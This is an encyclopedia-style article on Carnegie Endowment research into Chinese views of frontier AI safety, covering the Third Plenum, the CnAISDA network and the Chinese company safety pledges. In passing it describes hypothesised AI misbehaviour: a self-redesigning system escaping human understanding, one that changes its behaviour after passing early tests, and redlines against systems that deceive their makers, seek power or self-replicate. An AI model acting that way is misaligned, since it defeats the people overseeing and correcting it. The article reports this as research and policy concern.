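# Carnegie Endowment research on changing Chinese views of frontier AI safety

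## Growing concern among Chinese scientists and officials, 2020 to August 2024

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a foreign policy think tank in Washington. Since 2024 its researchers Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, with several colleagues, have examined whether scientists, officials and companies in China take catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) seriously, and what they do about them. The answer matters for policy in the United States, where some people argue against caution because they believe China is not being cautious. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites a 2025 congressional hearing at which the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken said he suspected nobody in China was having a comparable conversation about the risks, and that he worried more about America going too slowly.

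Sheehan and Singer co-direct Carnegie's China AI Initiative. Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page lists its materials as Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data, and its staff bring American and Chinese experts together for talks. According to his website, *About Matt*, Sheehan lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, and he then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, another think tank. Singer is fluent in Mandarin and has a doctorate in international relations. He convenes Track 2 dialogues (talks between non-governmental experts from different countries) and was lead writer of the report behind California's frontier AI law, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Scott Singer* page. Both men therefore take part in the debates they describe. Carnegie takes no institutional position on policy, so the conclusions are theirs alone.

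Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Catastrophic risks are possible harms on a very large scale. Examples include AI helping someone make a pathogen and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Researchers around the world disagree about how likely such outcomes are. Sheehan examines only what people in China think about these risks and takes no position on their likelihood.

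The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety or security. An official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean keeping models under human control, protecting networks from hackers, or preventing chatbots from discussing forbidden political subjects. A translator for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, added a note on the word when it appeared in a draft Chinese AI law. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not make the meaning clear.

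### The first warnings

Sheehan (2024) made the fullest early case that Chinese views had changed, in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. In his account, concern about extreme risks from AI emerged among a small group of elite scientists around 2020, grew after the release of ChatGPT, and seemed to be gaining some ground among the country's leaders by the summer of 2024.

His first example is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Wen Gao, the last of seven authors, is director of a major AI laboratory and a dean at Peking University. The paper considers machines capable of every kind of intelligent behaviour, unlike existing systems, which needed a separate design for each task. People can control the first version of such a machine, but if it can redesign itself, it may do so more efficiently than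 its makers. Each version will then be better at producing the next, until people can no longer understand the machine. Early tests would give little reassurance, because a system that can plan may change its behaviour later. The paper concludes that if this "intelligence explosion" happens, the default result "will inevitably be catastrophic". Its proposed remedies include models whose workings people can interpret, explicit limits on what a system may do, and outside monitoring that can interrupt it.

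None of this was new, as Sheehan granted. What caught his attention was Gao's standing. Gao sits on several high-level advisory bodies, and in 2018 he had led the only study session on AI that the Politburo, the top leadership body of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), had held by the time of Sheehan's article. (It held another in April 2025, which Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) describes.)

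The paper is weaker than its use might suggest. Logogram found it meandering and in places confused. "Consciousness" seems to mean efficient, human-like learning in one section and evasion of human control in another, and the paper describes using evolutionary algorithms to give a machine human values as feasible in one paragraph and extremely difficult in the next. Liu and his coauthors also complained that Chinese universities and companies cared more about developing AI than about the security of general-purpose systems. The paper is therefore decent evidence that the idea had reached influential people by 2021, but rather poor evidence that it had spread among them.

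The first policy document on Sheehan's list is a set of ethical norms that an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued in September 2021. It includes an instruction to "ensure that AI is always under human control", which Sheehan took as the first hint that frontier safety had entered policy. The full text, translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), makes this evidence look weaker, because the line closes an item about people's rights to refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction and shut a system down. The instruction could be read as a guard against runaway machines or as consumer protection. The drafters specified no means of enforcement, and Sheehan called the norms soft law from a single ministry.

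The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, wrote binding regulations on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and on deepfakes, which took effect in January 2023. Companies had to carry out *anquan* assessments of their algorithms, chiefly to stop the spread of politically sensitive material and content that infringed citizens' rights. So *anquan* already had a working legal meaning in AI regulation, mostly about content, before the government had written any rule about loss of control.

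### Scientists after ChatGPT

Chinese discussion of frontier AI safety picked up within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, devoted a full day of its conference to the subject. The most important voice was Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, during a long American career, and returned to China in 2004 to found an elite class whose graduates now run leading AI start-ups. He had mentioned safety in talks since about 2020, and in 2023 he did so more often and more urgently. That October he coauthored a paper with others including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Lan Xue, chair of the committee that had written the 2021 norms. They warned of large-scale loss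 of life and even human extinction, and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Yao also helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. He convened the first in October 2023 with Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), an account by the organisers at the research group FAR.AI. The second, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of redlines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that developers agree a system must not have. The participants wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, help to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The newsletter AI Safety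 in China counted 24 signatories, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The head of the start-up Zhipu also signed, two months before his company joined the Seoul Commitments, a set of international safety pledges.

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists took their list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). FAR.AI did not name the officials, and their enthusiasm may have been only politeness, but the report is evidence of contact between the scientists and the government. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists later meetings in Venice, Shanghai and London.

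Logogram thinks this concern is unlikely to be a performance for foreigners, since many of the relevant speeches were in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and were not promoted abroad. It is more plausible that some experts comment on AI risk largely to be seen as among the world's farsighted technologists, especially if they have done little work on the subject. Huang Tiejun, another author of the 2021 paper, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training larger models, but the Beijing academy he chairs has not produced much safety research, while Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced a good deal.

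The scientists also disagreed with one another. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao and Zhou argued that research effort urgently needed to shift towards safety, while Gao, the coauthor of the alarming 2021 paper, called general-purpose machine intelligence a distant possibility. Sheehan, who spoke on a panel at the same conference, noted that most Chinese safety research came from universities and that the leading companies published relatively little.

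### How ideas reach the leadership

Statements by professors carry more weight if professors can influence government, and Sheehan's earlier work gives his reason for thinking they can. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) traced the clauses of China's AI rules back to the people who first proposed them, and described the process as a funnel with four layers. In the first, a change in the world creates a problem. In the second, President Xi Jinping's outlook and the Party's ideology determine what sort of problem it is and which answers are unacceptable. In the third, the "world of ideas", academics, think tanks, journalists and companies debate solutions. In the fourth, ministries compete to turn the results into rules. Ideas also move back and forth between the layers. For example, the rules on recommendation algorithms include protections for delivery workers because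 journalists and scholars had documented how scheduling software put couriers in danger.

Sheehan found no sign that Xi had micromanaged the AI rules as he had other matters, such as the COVID-19 lockdowns, and experts had unusual leeway because the subject was new. Academics also fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese business leaders are less able, or less inclined, to shape public debate than their American counterparts.

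The funnel shows that a channel exists, but not whether a given message has passed through it, and the channel may have narrowed since. When Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, asked what the top leaders understand of AI, Sheehan answered that "we don't really know". He pointed to indirect signs, such as a congratulatory letter from Xi to Yao. He also said that since the generative AI rules of August 2023 the Politburo had wanted a more direct hand in AI governance, which it now saw as a question of national power. The funnel model may fit less well now, because it was built on rules that the leadership mostly left to others.

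By late 2023 China's top leadership was calling for control of AI. In October Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for international governance. Its call to keep AI always under human control echoed the norms of 2021. Weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended the AI Safety Summit in Britain, where China and twenty-eight other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks.

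Sheehan acknowledged that China might have signed the declaration to keep a role in international governance rather than out of concern about safety. Chinese officials had often said they feared being excluded, and the declaration imposed no new requirements on anyone. The same motive could explain Xi's initiative nearly as well. A text written for foreign readers probably can't rule out this motive, which is why Sheehan gave so much attention to a document that the Party had written for itself.

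### The Third Plenum decision

A Third Plenum is a meeting, usually held every five years, at which the CCP's leaders set their plans for the economy and society. The CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), adopted at the plenum on 18 July, contains one clause on AI safety. In the official English version, the leaders promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translated the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds closer to actual rules. Both versions translate *anquan* as "safety", so comparing them does not resolve the main ambiguity.

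Sheehan inferred from the clause's position that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics. The clause appears in the part on national security, in a subsection on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning for biological hazards. He was confident that the leaders did not mean chatbot content, because generative AI has a separate clause in another section.

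That last inference is the strongest part of the reading. Hutong Research's *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), a consultancy's note to clients, drew the opposite conclusion from the same decision, that Beijing still saw AI governance through a "content-centric" lens. But the consultants relied on the generative AI clause and did not discuss the safety clause. The comparison with disasters is easier to dispute. The text in Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* shows that the safety clause shares a sentence with a promise to strengthen cybersecurity, so the clause could be read as referring to protection against hackers. Sheehan mentioned the cybersecurity promise, called it vague, and gave more weight to the rest of the list.

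Official commentary in the following weeks did not resolve the matter. The explainer issued with the decision covered employment, privacy and "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention frontier risks. An article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came much closer to Western usage, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and the controllability of large general-purpose models.

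This evidence suggests that the leadership regarded AI as a possible source of large-scale public harm and meant to supervise it somehow. It is impossible to tell from the text whether anyone in the Politburo was thinking of loss of control, or how much they cared. According to Bit Wise, the document runs to about fifty pages and 300 reform measures, and mentions AI four times. Sheehan's first reaction online was "Big deal, imho", but by late August he called the picture mixed and the intended risks unclear. The next five-year plan gives his reading some support. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found that the plan provides for safety monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, which are terms used in disaster management.

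### The dispute over convergence

In July 2025 Alex Colville, who had interviewed Sheehan the year before, criticised this line of work in an article for the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and political language. He named Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and wrote of an "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of safety. His main evidence was a set of standards that the CAC had released that March, which require developers to guard against 31 risks. The first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Colville also tested approved chatbots. When he asked in English for exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's cultural policy. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025),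 a study of AI and human rights in China, treats the subject similarly under the heading "AI safety as political control in China".

This is a strong reply to Clark, who had written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us", but it mostly misses Sheehan's argument. Sheehan's article explains the double meaning of *anquan* before presenting any evidence, and treats the CAC's assessments as content control. In the interview, he told Colville that the Party had mostly used AI *anquan* to refer to ideology, political stability and content, and that a second usage, closer to the Western one, was now appearing beside the first. A chatbot's evasions about Uyghurs confirm that the older usage persists, which Sheehan had never denied, but they are not evidence of whether officials also fear losing control of a system. Colville's own organisation, the China Media Project, had drawn much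 the same conclusion as Sheehan from the plenum. Its *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) said the plenum's decision "made it clear that AI safety has moved rapidly up the Party's agenda".

The criticism of the interview is partly justified. Sheehan said in it that AI safety, in policy documents and at the scientists' dialogues, referred "quite specifically" to AI escaping human control or to very large-scale catastrophe. That is true of the dialogues, but his claim about the policy documents goes further than his article of three weeks earlier, in which he wrote that the risks the Party had in mind remained unclear. Colville is also right about the pressure on companies. A developer who wants to launch a chatbot in China has to satisfy the CAC, and entrepreneurs in Shanghai told Sheehan that the CAC was constantly testing models for unacceptable content in 2024.

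Sheehan did not expect safety concerns to displace China's ambitions in AI either. Chinese policy advisers like to repeat an old Party phrase that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and he thought China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about the dangers of AI. He thought binding agreements between the two countries were unlikely, but saw more room for narrow technical exchanges like those on nuclear safeguards during the Cold War.

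He proposed to work out what the Party meant by its clause by watching which rules and institutions the government created. One sign would be rules requiring developers to test their models for particular frontier risks, using the evaluations that a handful of Chinese laboratories, some state-affiliated, had already begun to produce. A stronger sign would be a Chinese equivalent of the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that Britain and the United States had founded in 2023 to test advanced models. Rumours of such a plan spread among AI specialists in Beijing throughout 2024, but the government had announced nothing, and several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance. The Chinese counterpart, a network of existing institutions named CnAISDA, appeared in February 2025.

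## China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, from 2024

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) calls itself China's version of an AI safety institute. Four months after its launch, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) published the first detailed account of it, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and Party documents. They saw CnAISDA as a victory for a small group of Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks, but thought the government had probably backed it mainly to keep China in international discussions. CnAISDA tested no models and seemed to have no staff or budget of its own.

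In October 2024, before CnAISDA existed, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest published *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It identified government-linked Chinese institutions whose work resembled that of the British and American institutes, including most of CnAISDA's eventual members.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

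Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which a Chinese delegation attended. The British institute planned to test models for future dangers, such as a chatbot helping a novice launch a cyberattack. According to Singer and colleagues, the institutes gave an example to copy to some Chinese "policy entrepreneurs", experts who use their knowledge and connections to turn an idea into policy.

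The first public sign of a Chinese institute came in June 2024, during a safety panel at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference. Several of the Chinese panellists, responding to remarks by the US-based researcher Max Tegmark, were enthusiastic about creating such an institute. A month later, the Third Plenum promised an AI safety supervision system, which some people took as encouragement.

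Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed by setting up their own institutions, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as the rough equivalent of a safety institute. The name is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA uses today. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by Stanford University's DigiChina project days before the launch, reports a second website with the same Chinese name, online since at least September 2024, which listed no people or organisations. The name was therefore in circulation about five months before the official announcement. The largest gap in Singer and colleagues' history is that they do not say who settled the contest,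 or when.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions, but China was not among the ten founding members, and DigiChina could not establish why. Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow, the organisers may have preferred like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

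CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University introduced it there as China's counterpart to the institutes abroad. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit as Xi's special envoy, but Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, an attendee's account, described the government delegation as low-key. The timing was awkward because the new American vice president, JD Vance, used his summit speech to dismiss "hand-wringing about safety".

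The organisers handed out a document with six proposals. They wanted the United Nations to be the central forum for AI governance, with safety institutes exchanging good practice alongside it. They also called for cooperation against terrorists and criminals who use AI, scientific agreement on redlines, and help for countries with less capacity. The English text includes warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese text includes early warning about such systems but not thresholds, which makes the English version slightly firmer. Neither version gives CnAISDA a specific job.

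### A network centred on Tsinghua

CnAISDA has eight founding members. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research organizations: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two are under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential technical think tank, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

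Singer and colleagues attribute this design to an earlier contest among several institutions with a claim to be China's safety institute. Forming a network spared the government from choosing one. Each member keeps its own work and gains some international standing, and the Party can still decide later who should be in charge of frontier AI in China.

CnAISDA's membership was still somewhat selective. DigiChina noticed that the member list leaves out the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, and a similarly named group in Shanghai. Yet Zeng appears on CnAISDA's website, and his employer, the Institute of Automation, is a member.

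Tsinghua is clearly the centre of CnAISDA, since the organisation's address and telephone number are both there. Singer and colleagues consider the university especially well placed to bring policy ideas to China's leadership. It is perhaps the country's leading university for science and engineering, has had close ties to foreign universities since its founding, and employs Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying.

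One member, CCID, puzzled Singer and colleagues because it had played little part in international discussions of AI. It provides research and technical services to the government and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. CCID might be in CnAISDA simply to handle administration or, since its business is industrial development, to balance the members who care most about safety. Singer and colleagues leave the question open, and both explanations could be true.

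The name reflects the same balance, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues raise the possibility that this stresses safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. The word order is modest evidence, but it fits a body whose website existed only in English.

CnAISDA's tie to the government was the hardest thing to determine. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", without naming a ministry. Singer and colleagues guessed that the supporter might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning body, which had recently taken a larger role in AI. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the NDRC, said publicly that several institutions had founded CnAISDA with the government's support. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) called this the first such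 confirmation by an official. Huo's statement makes the guess about the NDRC more plausible but does not prove it or specify what the support consists of.

### Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi

Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to matter mostly through the people and institutions it made more prominent. Besides Yao, they profiled three.

Fu Ying, the former vice minister and one of the highest-ranking women in the foreign ministry's history, became CnAISDA's main public voice, although she was missing from its website. She announced it in Paris and in an English-language article for the *South China Morning Post*. She leads a Tsinghua centre on international security that has long held talks with Americans. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count fourteen rounds with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection on AI in China and the United States from the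 same centre. In 2019 Fu also led the drafting of AI principles that included keeping systems controllable. In her article she disputed Yoshua Bengio's warnings about releasing powerful models openly, as many Chinese companies do. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that more people can find their faults.

Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, has the strongest connections to domestic policy. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which makes recommendations on Chinese regulation and co-hosted the Paris launch. He also led the drafting of a report by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good.

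Zeng Yi has made the starkest public warnings of the three. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction, and he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement listing that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He sits on the national committee for AI governance and served on the UN's advisory body on AI. In April 2026 he told a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American group that warns about superintelligence. MIRI chose the memo's quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, but Zeng has said much the same for years.

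These careers suggest that the experts' concern predates the Paris summit, and they show that most of their influence predates CnAISDA. If Xue changes a regulation, he will probably do it as an adviser to the State Council, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether CnAISDA helped.

### Comparison with other institutes

Unlike CnAISDA, the institutes in Britain and the United States were new government organisations. The British institute started with £50 million a year and came to employ more than 100 people. Both institutes tested for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and did their own research. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

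The British and American bodies are not regulators. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a mid-2026 briefing on the planned US–China talks, explains that CAISI's arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others are voluntary and that it cannot control the release of a model. Its position is also fragile. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. CAISI differs from CnAISDA mainly in having evaluators who work regularly with the leading companies on their advanced models. CnAISDA appears to have good relations with Chinese companies, but Asia Society saw no testers working with them as closely.

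CnAISDA spreads its work over existing organisations, as the Canadian, French and Indian institutes do, but its subject matter is closer to that of the original British and American institutes. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's launch document referred to existential risk a month later. Singer and colleagues considered this return to the original concern one of CnAISDA's notable features.

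Several CnAISDA members, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy, have tested models. Their tests range from whether a model produces content the Chinese government dislikes to whether it will advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues warned that the quality of these tests was sometimes unclear. The Shanghai laboratory followed with more substantial work in July 2025, when it published a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, and a report that applied it to 18 Chinese and foreign models. The risks included cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication, and the testers used Inspect, software built by the British institute. CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register for its own safety assessments in 2026, according to the newsletter ChinAI.

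CnAISDA's members do all of this testing under their own names, and several were testing before CnAISDA existed. Crediting CnAISDA with their work would make it look far more like the British institute than it is.

### Why the state supported it

Singer and colleagues considered whether the government supported CnAISDA because Chinese leaders worried about catastrophic risks or because they wanted to take part wherever other countries discuss the rules for AI. They mostly favored the second explanation, though they considered the experts' own worry authentic. CnAISDA gave the leadership a way into discussions outside the United Nations, the forum it usually prefers. It also imposed no safety requirements on Chinese developers at a time when the success of the start-up DeepSeek had made AI central to hopes for economic growth.

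The circumstances support that answer. The launch took place abroad, with no visible budget, three months after the San Francisco meeting had gone ahead without China as a member. The strongest evidence against that answer is the launch document's language on existential risk, which France and India had not used. But the document addressed foreigners at a summit, and as with China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, a government that only wanted admission could have accepted all of it.

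In April 2025, Xi addressed the Politburo's second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, terms that later appeared in the five-year plan. Singer and colleagues read the summary as a sign that the leaders themselves were concerned, that regulation might follow, and that the people around CnAISDA might be shaping the leadership's thinking.

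The first half of that reading is reasonable, since these are concrete measures and the text came from a meeting of the Party's own leaders. The second half is more speculative, because the Third Plenum had promised AI safety supervision seven months before CnAISDA was launched, and nothing in the summary links Xi's words to CnAISDA's members. The academic who briefed the Politburo that day, former Xi'an Jiaotong University president Zheng Nanning, is not among the four people the paper profiles. Concordia AI reports that Zheng had not previously spoken in public on frontier safety, but told the World AI Conference that July that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". So someone with this worry did brief the Politburo, but it is not known whether he raised it at the session or got it from Yao, Xue or Zeng.

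### The record since the launch

Singer and colleagues named the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of CnAISDA's influence within China. They would look at how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety there and whether concrete commitments followed.

CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary session at the conference, the first in the event's history to focus explicitly on safety. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yao, and the head of CAICT warned about AI's use in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The organisers also released a revised version of the Chinese companies' safety pledges. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and said people should always control AI, but according to Concordia AI, his message had barely changed from the year before. The governance plan released there contained detailed safety proposals but named no government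 body to carry them out.

In October 2025, the three authors wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. They called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" and said it had taken little substantive action against large-scale risks. They still valued it as an official channel to Chinese experts and thought the Shanghai laboratory's testing was a promising sign.

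This assessment was fair, and more sober than the June paper's. But the test was rather poorly chosen, because a body built to talk to foreigners should be expected to do well at an international conference, and its success there reveals little about its influence over Chinese ministries. The authors also have inside knowledge of this community. Carnegie co-hosted a workshop on AI emergencies alongside the same conference, and its partners included Fu's centre and Xue's institute. This access makes their account so detailed, but it also gives them some reason to think well of the people in it. The October article doesn't read as if they were lenient, however.

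On 18 July 2026, during that year's World AI Conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure for more than 70 people, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, and foreign embassy staff. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on automated testing, while other speakers covered safety benchmarks and a scale for rating how well an organisation manages safety. Participants also discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have. The account still describes CnAISDA as a platform for dialogue and cooperation, and does not mention any power to inspect companies or see models before release.

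Asia Society also concluded that CnAISDA does not test models and that China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. Its briefing suggested that official talks with the United States might push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few of CnAISDA's member institutions. US officials, including those at CAISI, had not yet engaged seriously with China's safety community, and the Beijing Academy had been on a US trade blacklist since March 2025.

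Two Asia Society fellows returned from Shanghai with different impressions. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo argues that foreigners had been wrong to keep asking where China's safety institute was. He saw a network in which the Shanghai laboratory builds the tools for testing and the Beijing institutions define the risks. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still meant security and control of information, and found that companies mostly treated it as a matter of compliance. The two accounts can largely be reconciled, because Triolo was mainly describing safety researchers and Graylin was describing companies and regulators. Connecting the two groups would require an institution with legal authority, and Triolo found little public evidence that even the Shanghai laboratory could demand access to another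 developer's unreleased model.

In 2025 Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation, which China had just proposed, would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation, WAICO, opened in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xi gave the keynote speech. WAICO has more political weight than CnAISDA, as the prediction implied, but so far has not replaced it. WAICO's early programme is about training and infrastructure for developing countries, and CnAISDA held its dialogue on testing two days after WAICO's founders signed.

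Within China, other bodies have done work that might have gone to CnAISDA. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, produced the third version of China's AI safety governance framework, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed in September 2026. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that in the same month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Chen is one of the Party's most powerful security officials, and he evidently did not think the work of building such a system was finished two years after the Third Plenum. CnAISDA's lack of powers is a poor measure of how much the Chinese state worries about AI, because the state has been acting on that worry through other bodies.

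## Company safety pledges and government standards, from December 2024

On 24 December 2024, about seven weeks before the launch of CnAISDA, seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary pledges called the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. One signatory was DeepSeek, whose R1 model made it world-famous a month later. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) described a "surprising consensus" between American and Chinese developers, because the pledges resembled the Seoul Commitments of May 2024. However, the Chinese companies left out the central promise of the Seoul text, which was to decide in advance which risks would make them stop.

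### Two sets of promises

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Beijing start-up Zhipu, agreed to the Seoul Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies were to set redlines and explain what they would do if a model reached one. The UK government announced at the time that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

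The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six promises. Under three of them, each company will appoint a safety lead and set up a specialist team, have experts attack each model before release to find its faults (red-teaming), and tell the public about the model's capabilities, limitations and risks. Singer found these three promises in both texts, sometimes in identical language.

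The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul one on ordinary computer security. The signatories promise to detect tampering with their training data, encrypt users' data and regularly stage mock break-ins on their own infrastructure. They also promise "appropriate" safety measures when they release models openly. Their last commitment is to research frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in robots and in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

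Singer inferred that Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese pledges. He saw a pattern in which China launches its own version of an international idea, in Party language, before joining the international one, as when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Concordia AI reports some support for the inference: CAICT cited the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic when it asked the signatories to share their methods for evaluating risk.

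However, the two texts are more alike in procedure than in purpose. Singer describes the red-teaming in both as a way to identify severe threats, but the Chinese signatories pledged to focus on a large model's reasoning and decision-making, and on its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could do all of this without checking whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. Their closest equivalent to a redline is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", and companies do not have to halt anything if a model fails to meet one.

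### The signatories

Singer counted sixteen of the seventeen companies as new to such promises, because Zhipu had already signed in Seoul. The two lists together then held thirty-two companies. (Singer and Sheehan later wrote that sixteen companies had made the domestic pledges, which looks like a slip between the two figures.)

The Chinese list uses legal names, so some familiar companies are hard to recognize. Beijing Volcano Engine belongs to ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, and Shanghai Xiyu is the start-up MiniMax. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei also signed. Two prominent model developers, Moonshot and StepFun, were not among the first signatories.

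Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul Commitments at the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February, just before the summit, that two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed, along with Nvidia and the American company Magic. The UK government has not updated its list of signatories since that day. Both start-ups had already signed the domestic pledges, so their signing did not increase the number of Chinese companies with a pledge of some kind. DeepSeek and the largest Chinese technology companies did not sign.

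Singer said the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and he thought the companies' absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest. Nearly two years after Paris, reluctance seems the simpler explanation, at least for the large companies.

### From pledge to regulation

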